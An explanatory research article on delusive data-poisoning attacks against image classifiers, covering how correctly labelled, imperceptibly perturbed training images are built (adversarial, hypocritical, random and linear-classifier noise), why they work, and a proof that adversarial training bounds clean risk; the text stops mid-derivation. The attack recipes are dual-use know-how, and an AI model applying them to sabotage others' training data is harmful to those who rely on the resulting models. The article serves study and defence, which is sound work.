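# Delusive Attacks on Training Data and the Adversarial-Risk Bound Behind Adversarial Training as a Defence

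## What a delusive attack is

A delusive attack sabotages a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker changes the training inputs by a small, bounded amount and leaves every label correct, so that a model trained on the altered data performs badly on unaltered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers also call these attacks "availability attacks" or, when the person altering the data wants to protect it, "unlearnable examples". One defence is adversarial training, in which the learner looks for a damaging perturbation of each input and trains on the perturbed version. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that the quantity this method tries to minimise is an upper bound on the model's expected loss on clean data, so long as the defender allows for perturbations at least as large as the attacker's.

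Suppose a company trains an image classifier on pictures scraped from the web. The pictures look normal, and when someone on the team checks a few hundred of them, every label is right. The training error falls, but the classifier then gets nearly all clean photographs wrong. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) measured how far accuracy can drop. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, classified 66.00% of clean test images correctly when trained on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, but only 2.26% when trained on a perturbed copy of the same images. Random guessing would get 1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%.

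The company may not notice in time. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), observes that such attacks usually show up in routine metrics such as accuracy, because the damage is so large. But this only helps if the metrics are measured on clean data. A test set taken from the same scrape is perturbed too, and a model that has learned to rely on the perturbations can score well on it.

### Origin of the term

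The word "delusive" comes from computer security. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied programs that learn to recognise network worms. Their main example, Polygraph, collects samples of worm traffic, finds byte strings that the samples share, and turns those strings into a signature for blocking later copies. But the worm's author writes the samples. Earlier work had attacked Polygraph by getting harmless traffic labelled as worm traffic, which more reliable labelling can prevent. Newsome and colleagues showed that an attack can work even when the labels are correct. Their "delusive adversary" supplies genuine worms padded with irrelevant byte strings, which the learner builds into its signature. The adversary then leaves one of those strings out of the next worm, and the signature no longer matches.

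In a model of an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, the learner had a correct signature after about 5,000 infections when the worm varied everything it could but added no padding strings. With 400 padding strings, the worm infected 330,000 machines.

That early version had no limit on how far a sample could change, apart from the number of bytes the author cared to append. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, worked with deep networks and a strict limit. They trained one neural network to generate faint noise for each training image, so that a classifier trained on the noisy images would do as badly as possible on clean ones. Clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class ImageNet task it fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to a coin toss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it went from 99.32% to 0.25%, far below the 10% that guessing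 would give, so that classifier had learned something systematically wrong. (The MNIST noise could shift a pixel by 0.3 of the full grey scale, which is a lot to call imperceptible.)

Tao and colleagues credit this work with first showing that delusive attacks are feasible against deep networks, and they equate its threat with the delusive adversary of 2006. Its priority is not entirely clear, though, because *TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) presented another imperceptible poisoning method for deep networks the same year as this work.

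### The game

Tao and colleagues describe the attack as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. A clean training set of *n* examples, each an input *x* with its label *y*, comes from the clean distribution D. The finished model will face the same distribution.
2. The attacker moves some or all of the inputs, each by a distance of at most ε, and leaves the labels alone. The number ε is the attack budget.
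3. The defender receives the perturbed set and trains a model on it.
4. The model's expected loss on D decides the outcome. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low.

The attacker does not alter the test data and does not need to know which model the defender will train. Feng and colleagues computed their noise against one small network and found that it also spoiled training for several larger architectures and, on MNIST, for random forests and support vector machines, which are not neural networks.

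The attacker does need to be able to alter almost all of the training data. Liu and colleagues found that perturbing only part of a dataset cannot substantially reduce test accuracy, presumably because the model can still learn enough from the clean remainder. The danger is therefore greatest when a single party has handled nearly the whole dataset. Data scraped from thousands of unrelated sources is much harder to attack, though a single class within it may not be. Huang, Ma and colleagues report in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) that they could tailor their noise to one class alone.

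The budget ε is defined relative to a measure of distance between images. A computer stores a colour image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The ε-ball around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it, and researchers mostly use two distances.

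Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Liu and colleagues use this budget and note that earlier studies commonly treat it as imperceptible.

The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Tao and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for many of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, that budget allows a change of about 2.3 levels each. The attacker could instead change a single colour value by 127 levels. Budgets in the two norms can't be compared directly, since a perturbation that changes every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8 levels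 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

### The attacker's objective

Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of a model f on one example, some number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The risk of f on a distribution P is its average loss there:

$$R(f, P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

The clean risk, R(f, D), is the risk on the distribution D on which the model will be used. Many papers call it natural risk, and call clean accuracy natural accuracy. Standard training is meant to minimise risk on the training data, which after an attack comes from a perturbed distribution, D̂, chosen by the attacker.

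The attacker's problem then has two levels, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\hat D \in B_{W_\infty}(D,\,\varepsilon)} R(f_{\hat D}, D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\hat D} = \arg\min_f R(f, \hat D)$$

The part after "subject to" describes the defender, who picks the model that fits D̂ best. The part before it describes the attacker, who chooses, among all the distributions within budget, the D̂ whose best-fitting model does worst on D. The attack is possible because the two levels use different data, so a model can be excellent on D̂ and useless on D.

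Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for deep networks, because evaluating each candidate D̂ requires training a new model. Practical attacks approximate the problem or use a shortcut instead. The formula also assumes that the defender uses standard training, so the attacker has not planned for a defender who minimises something else.

The set under the "max" needs a proper definition. B_W∞(D, ε) is the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D, and it contains all distributions that one can reach from D by moving every point at most ε. To make this exact, start with the cost of turning one labelled example into another:

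$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \Delta(x,x') + \infty\cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y'\}$$

Here Δ is the chosen distance between inputs, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. The second term is zero if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. A transport plan γ pairs up the probability in D with the probability in D̂, and the p-th Wasserstein distance is an average cost under the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(D,\hat D) = \Big(\inf_\gamma \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[c^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

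As p grows, the longest moves count for more, and in the limit, W∞ depends only on the longest move, ignoring moves with probability zero. An attacker who moves 1% of the images by 100ε and leaves the rest alone moves images by ε on average, so a W₁ ball of radius ε would allow the attack. The ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius will generally rule it out, because it limits each point's move to ε separately, as the game does.

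The infinite term rules out any attack that changes the proportions of the classes. Suppose the attacker relabels one cat in a million as a dog and changes nothing else. The share of dogs is now slightly higher in D̂ than in D, so any plan has to pair some cats with dogs. The cost is then infinite however small the fraction, and no finite budget allows the attack. For the same reason, the ball excludes attacks that change the proportions by adding or deleting examples.

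The cost function guarantees that each example keeps its label, but whether that label is still correct depends on ε. With a large enough budget, the attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog that is still labelled "cat". Tao and colleagues therefore assume that any input within ε of the original still deserves the original label. That seems safe for photographs at ε = 8/255. They also treat the training set as an unordered sample and exclude sequential data, where an attacker could exploit the order of the examples.

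### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Clean risk scores a model at each input as it stands. Adversarial risk scores it at the worst point nearby:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f, P; r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\Delta(x,x')\le r} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

The radius r is the defence budget. Tao and colleagues write ε for both the attack and defence budgets, but separate symbols are useful because a real defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. A model has low adversarial risk if its predictions are correct throughout the ball of radius r around each input.

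Adversarial training tries to minimise this quantity on the training data. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the usual method searches for a point with high loss using projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at the image or at a random point close to it. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and, if it has left the ball, projects back to the nearest point inside. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this projection clips any colour value that is more than r from its value in the original image back to that limit. After several steps, the learner updates the model on the resulting image with the original label.

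Researchers developed adversarial training to protect finished models against manipulated inputs, but it is also relevant to poisoned training data because of what an ordinary model learns. Some of the patterns that predict a label are robust, such as the overall shape of a cat. Others are non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. For example, a faint texture might make certain pixels a level or two brighter in cat pictures than in dog pictures. Over thousands of pixels, this difference may predict the label very well, yet a perturbation budget of 8 levels is more than enough to reverse it. Standard training will use such a feature if it lowers the loss, and a delusive attacker can exploit that. Adversarial training discourages the model from relying on the feature.

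### Other attacks on data and models

In NIST's vocabulary, a delusive attack is a clean-label availability attack. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance until the model is no longer worth using. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. This is realistic in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software assigns the label.

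Label flipping is cruder than a delusive attack. The attacker gives training examples the wrong labels, which a careful audit can find. A backdoor attack instead trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so its clean accuracy, which a delusive attack is meant to reduce, can stay high. Some backdoor attacks also keep the labels correct, so correct labels alone don't distinguish a delusive attack from a backdoor attack. Targeted poisoning is narrower still and is meant to change the model's predictions for a few chosen inputs.

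Delusive attacks are most similar to test-time adversarial examples, where the training data are clean and the attacker perturbs an input that the finished model has to classify. In their slides, Tao and colleagues describe adversarial examples as worst-case test data and delusive attacks as worst-case training data. Both attackers work within a small ball around a clean input, which is why a defence built for test time is also relevant to training data.

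The usual remedies for suspect training data, relabelling and filtering, do little against a delusive attack. Relabelling fails because the labels are already correct. Tao and colleagues point out that experts can confirm every label and the perturbed images will do just as much harm. Filtering, as NIST explains, relies on poisoned samples looking different from regular ones. If the attacker has perturbed every example, there are no regular ones to compare with, and even a perfect detector would discard the whole dataset. If only some examples are perturbed, a filter could work in principle, but it would discard correctly labelled images that could have helped a model that needs a lot of data. It would also have to detect the perturbed images, and *Unlearnable Examples* describes noise that resists common filtering methods.

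### Who the attacker is

The attacker may have a legitimate purpose. Feng and colleagues considered a data owner who agrees to release internal data for research but does not want the recipient to build a working model from it. Shen and colleagues designed their method to protect users' privacy, and Huang, Ma and colleagues tested theirs in a case study on face recognition. If an artist perturbs her pictures before posting them, and a firm scrapes them without asking and trains adversarially to get around the perturbation, the artist is the attacker and the firm is the defender.

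In the game that Tao and colleagues set out, the attacker perturbs the data and the defender trains on it. Papers written from the data owner's side often reverse these terms. Liu and colleagues call the data owner the defender and the scraper the attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protective uses, call them the protector and the adversary. Readers comparing results therefore need to check how each paper uses the terms, because a "successful defence" in one may be a successful attack in another. Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers have tested most protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, so a dataset described as "unlearnable" may never have been tested against a trainer who was seriously trying to learn from it.

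## How correctly labelled perturbations mislead standard training

A change of 8 levels out of 255 is hard to see amid the ordinary variation of a photograph, but a neural network can add up thousands of such changes. Suppose the attacker draws a random pattern of pluses and minuses for the class "cat" and moves every colour value in every cat picture up or down by 8 levels to match. A simple detector for this pattern measures each colour value from mid-grey, flips the sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and adds up the results. The perturbation contributes 8 levels from each of the picture's 3,072 colour values, or 24,576 in all, because the sign flips make every contribution positive. The photograph's own bright and dark values mostly cancel. If they typically lie 64 levels from mid-grey, what remains is around 64 × √3,072, or 3,500, which is about a seventh of the perturbation's total.

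Standard training rewards a network for using such a signal. The pattern appears in every cat picture and in no others, so a network that responds to it gets the training labels right and its loss falls quickly. Real cats vary in pose, colour and background, and their shape takes longer to learn. Once the loss is close to zero, so are the gradients that would have trained the network to recognise ears and whiskers. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the network has learned little that it can use to classify them.

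### Five ways to build the perturbation

Tao and colleagues built five attacks in 2021 to test their defence. Stronger methods have appeared since, but these five are still useful for identifying which properties of a perturbation make it harmful. The first four on the list need an ordinary classifier that the attacker has already trained on clean data.

- P1, adversarial perturbations: the attacker fixes a rule that pairs each class with a wrong one, say cats with dogs, and adjusts each cat picture until the classifier takes it for a dog. The label remains "cat".
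- P2, "hypocritical" perturbations: the attacker adjusts each cat picture so that the classifier becomes even surer that it is a cat.
- P3, universal adversarial perturbations: as in P1, but with a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every cat picture.
- P4, universal hypocritical perturbations: the same class-wide version of P2.
- P5, universal random perturbations: the attacker draws one pattern of random noise for each class and adds it to every picture in that class, without using a classifier.

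All five take far less computing time than the 2019 attack by Feng and colleagues, which tackles the two-level problem directly. On CIFAR-10 that attack took 7,411.9 minutes, a little over five days, nearly all of it spent training the network that generates the noise. P1 and P2 each took 38.5 minutes and P3 and P4 each took 30.5, including 25.9 minutes to train the classifier. P5 took 0.1 minutes. Tao and colleagues found that most of their attacks did about as much damage as the 2019 attack.

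### Why both directions do harm

With P1, the network trains on thousands of pictures labelled "cat" that contain dog-like texture, so it learns to associate that texture with "cat". It then misclassifies clean dog pictures because they contain the same texture.

P2 is more puzzling because it strengthens the evidence for the correct answer. Tao and colleagues explain that the helpful patterns appear in every perturbed picture but are relatively sparse in clean ones. A network that relies on them too heavily will do badly when they are faint or missing. Similarly, a radiologist trained only on scans with a faint outline around every tumour might do perfectly in training and then miss tumours in the clinic.

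When each picture gets its own perturbation, the wrong-class direction (P1) does more harm than P2. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way on data perturbed within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 15.70% after training on P1 data and 61.35% after training on P2 data. They also prove that the wrong-class direction does more harm in a simple Gaussian model. The class-wide versions lowered accuracy to 9.40% and 13.58%, and class-wide random noise lowered it to 10.12%, all close to the 10% expected from guessing. When every picture in a class carries the same pattern, how that pattern would affect a clean classifier seems to matter little.

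### Transfer to other networks

Tao and colleagues computed their perturbations with VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, and then trained four other architectures on the same perturbed data. The attacks also worked on VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, except that random noise failed on DenseNet-121. Tao and colleagues suggest that this architecture may be less prone to learning random patterns, but they did not test this, and they ran each experiment only once. In 2026, however, Liu and colleagues used a different kind of noise to reduce DenseNet-121's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.51% to 17.70%.

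More recent experiments suggest that transfer depends on depth. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-18 and tested them on eight architectures. One of the attacks was the error-minimising noise of Huang, Ma and colleagues, which resembles P2 except that the attacker keeps retraining the classifier while adjusting the noise. It kept accuracy below 28% on every modern deep network tested, including a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Small networks were sometimes almost unaffected. A 2021 attack by Fowl and colleagues, a stronger relative of P1, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21%, but a two-layer network trained on the same data reached 55.78%, against 56.15% on clean data.

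### What the network learns instead

The oldest explanation, non-robust features, comes from research on test-time adversarial examples. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues perturbed pictures towards a wrong class and labelled them as that class. Networks trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures still classified clean pictures with accuracy well above chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in clean data and help to predict its labels. Tao and colleagues adapted P1 from this experiment but kept the original labels.

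If the explanation is right, a network trained on P1 data should specifically mistake clean dogs for cats, and its accuracy could fall below chance. Some evidence supports this. Liu and colleagues note that one 2022 attack causes networks to map one class to another, and Feng and colleagues report below-chance accuracy on MNIST. But non-robust features can't easily explain P5, because random noise does not predict anything in clean photographs.

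Simplicity bias can explain how correctly labelled perturbations mislead standard training. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simplest predictive pattern and neglect others that predict the label just as well. Tao and colleagues tested three architectures on images that Shah and colleagues had used in earlier work to demonstrate this bias. Each image stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. All three networks scored at least 99.9%. When the digits were randomised, accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than chance, so the networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

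The digits are plainly visible, so on this explanation a harmful pattern does not have to be small or hidden, only easy for the architecture to learn. Architectures could differ in what they learn easily, which would allow for exceptions such as DenseNet-121, but DenseNet-121 scored 48.8% with randomised digits, as badly as the others. If a weaker bias did protect it from P5, that bias was weaker only for random noise, which comes close to restating the exception.

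Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, explained more precisely what "simple" means. They found that a linear classifier, which can only take weighted sums of the colour values, could usually predict the label from the perturbation alone. They then made noise with this property directly, drawing it from a different Gaussian distribution for each class. If their account is right, an attacker should be able to defeat deep networks without using one.

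Liu and colleagues confirmed it in 2026. Their attacker trains a linear classifier f on clean images and then chooses each perturbation δ to minimise

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

with λ set to 0.9. The first term is small when the classifier can read the label y from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the classifier finds all classes equally likely for the released image, x − δ. (Subtracting δ reverses the sign of the class signal, but a reversed signal marks the class just as well.) The method took 40.53 seconds on CIFAR-10, while the slowest of the network-based attacks that Liu and colleagues timed took about 15 hours. Trained on the result, four deep architectures besides ResNet-18 reached between 14.05% and 20.32% clean accuracy.

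They also checked what the network had learned by adding perturbations from the training set to randomly chosen clean test images. ResNet-18 predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, regardless of what the image showed.

So linear separability is enough to build an attack, but Zhu and colleagues show that it is not necessary. One attack they tested uses autoregressive noise, in which each colour value depends on its neighbours according to a class-specific rule. A linear classifier could fit only 42.09% of the training labels from this noise, compared with 99.32% for error-minimising noise, yet the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.41%. Across nine attacks, the rank correlation between the linear separability of the noise and the damage it did was only 0.03. Linear classifiers, which a linear shortcut should mislead most easily, still reached 32% to 37% accuracy on clean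 images after training on four kinds of perturbed data, compared with 39% after clean training.

These results are evidence against linear shortcuts as a full explanation, though the network may still use other shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues moved autoregressive noise onto other images, ResNet-18 predicted the label associated with the noise 99.52% of the time. ResNet-18's local filters can detect a rule relating neighbouring values that a linear classifier misses. In the same test, the figure was only about 18% for robust error-minimising noise, a variant designed to survive adversarial training, so the network does not seem to predict the label from that noise alone.

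The shortcut also has to lead to whatever the network is learning to predict. Zhu and colleagues tried error-minimising noise on SimCLR, a method that learns from pictures without labels, and accuracy only fell from 91.71% to 89.54%. (Attacks designed for such methods did far more damage.)

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that delusive attacks work by making the network behave more like a linear model. Their evidence is indirect. They trained networks on half-perturbed data and measured how much accuracy the networks lost to a single-step gradient attack at test time. Such attacks work best on nearly linear models. At a step of 1/255, the drop in accuracy was 9.60 to 25.44 percentage points larger than for networks trained on the clean half alone, depending on the delusive attack. But a network that relied on faint patterns would also lose accuracy in this test, so the result is equally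 consistent with the network learning non-robust features.

### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that could apply to every attack. Mutual information is the amount that one random quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. Write Z for the features a network extracts from a clean image and Z′ for those it extracts from the perturbed version. Their mutual information is

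$$I(Z,Z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

The claim is that delusive attacks work by reducing mutual information. This is very hard to estimate for features with many dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random directions and average the one-dimensional estimates. On ResNet-18 they obtained 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 for harmless random noise and 0.6400 for error-minimising noise. Their own attack, designed to reduce mutual information, gave 0.4969. The rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.78, much higher than for linear separability, and three other estimators showed a similar trend.

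Unlike the others, this account also predicts that perturbations do more harm to deeper networks. A linear model's features are just its input, so a small perturbation cannot change them much, whereas each layer of a deep network can amplify the change. When Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on data from their own attack, mutual information fell by 0.0377 and accuracy by 2.53 points. For ResNet-18, the falls were 0.2153 and 84.50 points. This may be why some attacks that severely damage large networks have little effect on small ones.

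The theory has also led to a strong attack. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the feature distribution, bunching each class's features together lowers an upper bound on mutual information. Perturbations built to do this reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.95%, and to 10.49% with half the usual perturbation budget.

It is less clear that the loss of mutual information causes the damage. In the paper's own measurements, error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.0722 under standard training and 0.0731 under adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70 points with standard training and only half a point with adversarial training. Random noise also lowers mutual information more under adversarial training. Subtracting its effect leaves reductions of 0.035 for standard training and 0.021 for adversarial training, a gap still far too small to explain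 the difference in accuracy.

The theoretical link is also loose. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on clean risk that rises as mutual information falls, but the risk itself doesn't have to rise with the bound. A network that relies only on the noise will also extract features that have little to do with the photograph, so low mutual information could be a result of a shortcut. The shortcut explanation still covers the most cases, provided that "easy to learn" means easy for the architecture being trained, but non-robust features are needed to explain why some attacks produce systematic errors.

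### When only part of the data is perturbed

An attacker who perturbs only part of the training set achieves little. Liu and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was between 88.74% and 90.62% with half the training images perturbed, between 79.80% and 85.70% with 80% perturbed, and between 70.37% and 82.47% with 90% perturbed.

Huang, Ma and colleagues suggested in 2021 that nearly all of a network's accuracy comes from the clean pictures in its training set. In the 2026 experiments with linear-classifier noise, a network trained on only the clean 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the perturbed 60% made almost no difference. With 5,000 clean pictures, accuracy was 68.78%. Adding 45,000 perturbed ones raised it to 74.81%, a smaller gain than another 5,000 clean pictures would have given.

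Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let α be the perturbed fraction of the data, η the learning rate, and L_c and L_u the average losses on the clean and perturbed pictures. A small training step changes the clean loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, the term with L_u is zero. The clean loss then falls as it would in training on the clean pictures alone, with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − α.

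The assumption holds only later in training. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. It started between 0.62 and 0.73, and after one epoch (one pass through the data) it was 1.000 for three of the eight attacks. By the tenth epoch it was close to zero for all of them. Early in training, perturbed pictures therefore push the network in much the same direction as clean ones, which might explain why 45,000 of them added a few points.

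The effect of an attack depends on the proportion of each class that is perturbed, rather than the proportion of the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues perturbed only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, 10% of the data, so the network had no clean aeroplanes to learn from. Under all nine attacks they tested, accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 4.0% or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 95%. On CIFAR-100, where one class is 1% of the data, two of the attacks failed, but the other seven reduced accuracy on the chosen class from 88% to between 1% and 26%. Losing all accuracy on that class lowers overall accuracy by less than one point, so a trainer would have to check each class separately to notice.

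## The bound on clean risk and its proof

The case for adversarial training depends on the distances between pictures, not on why delusive perturbations mislead a network, which researchers still dispute. If the attacker has moved a picture by at most ε, the clean picture is within ε of the one the defender received. A model that correctly classifies every picture within ε of the received one therefore also classifies the clean picture correctly, even though the defender never sees it.

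Tao and colleagues made this precise in Theorem 1 of their 2021 paper. Take any classifier f, any clean distribution D, and any perturbed distribution D̂ in the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D. Then

$$R(f,D)\;\le\;\max_{D'\in B_{W_\infty}(\hat D,\,\varepsilon)} R(f,D')\;=\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D;\varepsilon)$$

The defender wants the left term to be small but cannot measure it without clean data. The middle term is the highest risk that f has on any distribution within ε of D̂. The right term involves only D̂, and the defender tries to minimise it by adversarial training.

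The bound holds for every defence budget r ≥ ε, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, so increasing r cannot lower the maximum inside the adversarial risk. The bound can fail when r < ε. For example, if the attacker raises a red value from 120 to 128 and the defender checks only the values from 124 to 132, the model may be right throughout that range but wrong at the original value of 120.

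### A proof one point at a time

Let (x, y) be a clean example and x̂ the attacker's version of x, so that Δ(x, x̂) ≤ ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the ε-ball around x̂. The highest loss in a ball is at least the loss at any single point in it, and therefore

$$\ell(f(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{\Delta(\hat x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)$$

The same label y appears on both sides because the attacker leaves labels alone.

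The last step is to average over examples, which requires pairing clean inputs with perturbed ones. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that two distributions are within ε of each other in W∞ exactly when their points can be paired so that, with probability one, the two points in a pair are at most ε apart. Averaging the inequality over these pairs gives R(f, D) on the left and the adversarial risk on D̂ on the right, which proves the bound.

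The proof makes few assumptions. The loss need not be convex, and f need not be a neural network or come from adversarial training. Any distance works, provided that the attacker's limit and the defender's ball use the same one. The inequality holds even if ε is large enough to change the true labels, but then no model can be correct throughout every ball, and the right-hand side will be high.

The same argument shows what happens if the attacker breaks the rules on a few examples. Use the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and let q be the fraction of examples that the attacker moves by more than r or mislabels. The inequality can fail only on those examples, and by at most 1 on each, so

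$$R(f,D)\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D;r)+q$$

An attacker who moves 1% of the images a hundred times too far therefore weakens the bound by only one percentage point.

Defenders usually train with cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct label probability p. A bound on cross-entropy also limits the error rate. If the model picks a wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The clean error rate is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For example, if the adversarial cross-entropy is 0.2, the clean error rate is below 29%. Above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

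### The published proof

Tao and colleagues prove the bound using whole distributions instead of single points. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so if D̂ is within ε of D, then D is within ε of D̂ and lies in the ball around D̂. The highest risk over that ball is therefore at least the risk on D, which gives the inequality in the theorem.

For the equality, they rely on a known result that adversarial risk is the same as worst-case risk over an ∞-Wasserstein ball. For any distribution P,

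$$R_{\text{adv}}(f,P;\varepsilon)\;=\;\sup_{P'\in B_{W_\infty}(P,\,\varepsilon)}R(f,P')$$

Here "sup" is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists. Setting P = D̂ completes the proof.

The preprint states this result as Lemma 4, with two misprints. The left-hand side is the adversarial risk on D, but the ball on the right is centred at D̂ instead of D, and the expectation is over D instead of the varying distribution D′. As printed, the lemma equates adversarial risk with ordinary risk, which is false in general. The misprints do not affect Theorem 1, whose proof uses the correct version.

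To prove the correct version, take any P′ in the ball around P. P can be turned into P′ without moving any point by more than ε, so the one-point argument shows that the risk on P′ is at most the adversarial risk on P. For the other direction, move every input in P to the worst point within ε of it. The new distribution is within ε of P, and its ordinary risk equals the adversarial risk on P.

That last step assumes that every ball has a worst point and that the rule for choosing one is regular enough for the averages to be well defined. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove the equality under three main conditions. The inputs lie in a closed and bounded region of Euclidean space, distances are given by a norm, and the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value. Image classifiers usually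 meet all three conditions if one applies the result to each class separately. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the cross-entropy of an ordinary network changes continuously with the image.

Pydi and Jog prove the equality under a weaker condition. In Euclidean space, they require only that the loss be Lebesgue measurable, which practically every loss in use is. They also show that the details can matter in more abstract settings, where the adversarial risk of some classifiers may not be well defined, and they note that neglecting this has led to incorrect proofs in other theoretical work. These problems matter more for writing proofs than for training networks.

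The bound uses only the easier direction of the equality. The harder direction shows that the bound is as tight as the defender's information allows. A defender who knows only D̂ and ε cannot rule out any distribution in the ball around D̂ as the clean one. On some of these distributions, the risk of f equals the bound or comes arbitrarily close to it, so no smaller bound would hold for all of them. Minimising adversarial risk is therefore a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a given set of distributions.

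This is a pessimistic way to choose a model, because the worst distribution can be different for each model while the real clean distribution is fixed. But Pydi and Jog show that the pessimism is hard to avoid. They study a game between a classifier and an adversary who chooses distributions within the ball, and prove that it has an equilibrium when there are two classes, the loss is 0–1 and the classifier can be any rule. It follows that the ball contains a distribution on which no classifier can do better than the lowest achievable adversarial risk. If that risk is 20% on D̂, for example, the defender's data are consistent with a clean distribution on which every classifier gets at least 20% wrong. The real clean data may be much easier, but the defender would need other evidence to know that.

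### Linear models and earlier work

The use of robust optimisation for uncertain training inputs is older than Theorem 1. Kuhn and colleagues credit Soyster with proposing robust optimisation in 1973. They also cite Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009) among the work showing that popular regularisers, the penalties that discourage large weights, can double as protection against uncertain data. Linear regression is the simplest example. If the model predicts w·x and the loss is the absolute error, then

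$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|y-w\cdot(\hat x+\delta)\big|\;=\;\big|y-w\cdot\hat x\big|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Here ‖w‖₍*₎ is the dual norm, the most that a perturbation of length 1 can change the prediction. For an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adding the penalty ε‖w‖₍*₎ to the ordinary loss gives the adversarial loss exactly, so the defender doesn't have to search for bad perturbations. By the one-point argument, the average clean error is at most the average error on the perturbed data plus ε‖w‖₍*₎. Farokhi obtained a guarantee of this kind for linear regression on poisoned data.

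A similar bound holds for deep networks. If the loss changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, the clean risk is at most R(f, D̂) + εΛ. But Λ is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which can be very large for deep networks. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) identifies the explosion of this constant as the source of deep networks' vulnerability to test-time attacks. Adversarial risk gives a tighter bound because it depends only on how much the loss rises near each training input.

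### A ceiling that does not depend on the attack

The right-hand side of Theorem 1 depends on D̂, and so on what the attacker did. A short derivation using the triangle inequality goes beyond the published theorem and gives defenders a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does.

If x′ is within ε of the perturbed input x̂, and x̂ is within ε of the clean input x, then x′ is within 2ε of x. The ε-ball around each perturbed input therefore lies inside the 2ε-ball around the clean one, and every model g satisfies

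$$R_{\text{adv}}(g,\hat D;\varepsilon)\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(g,D;2\varepsilon)$$

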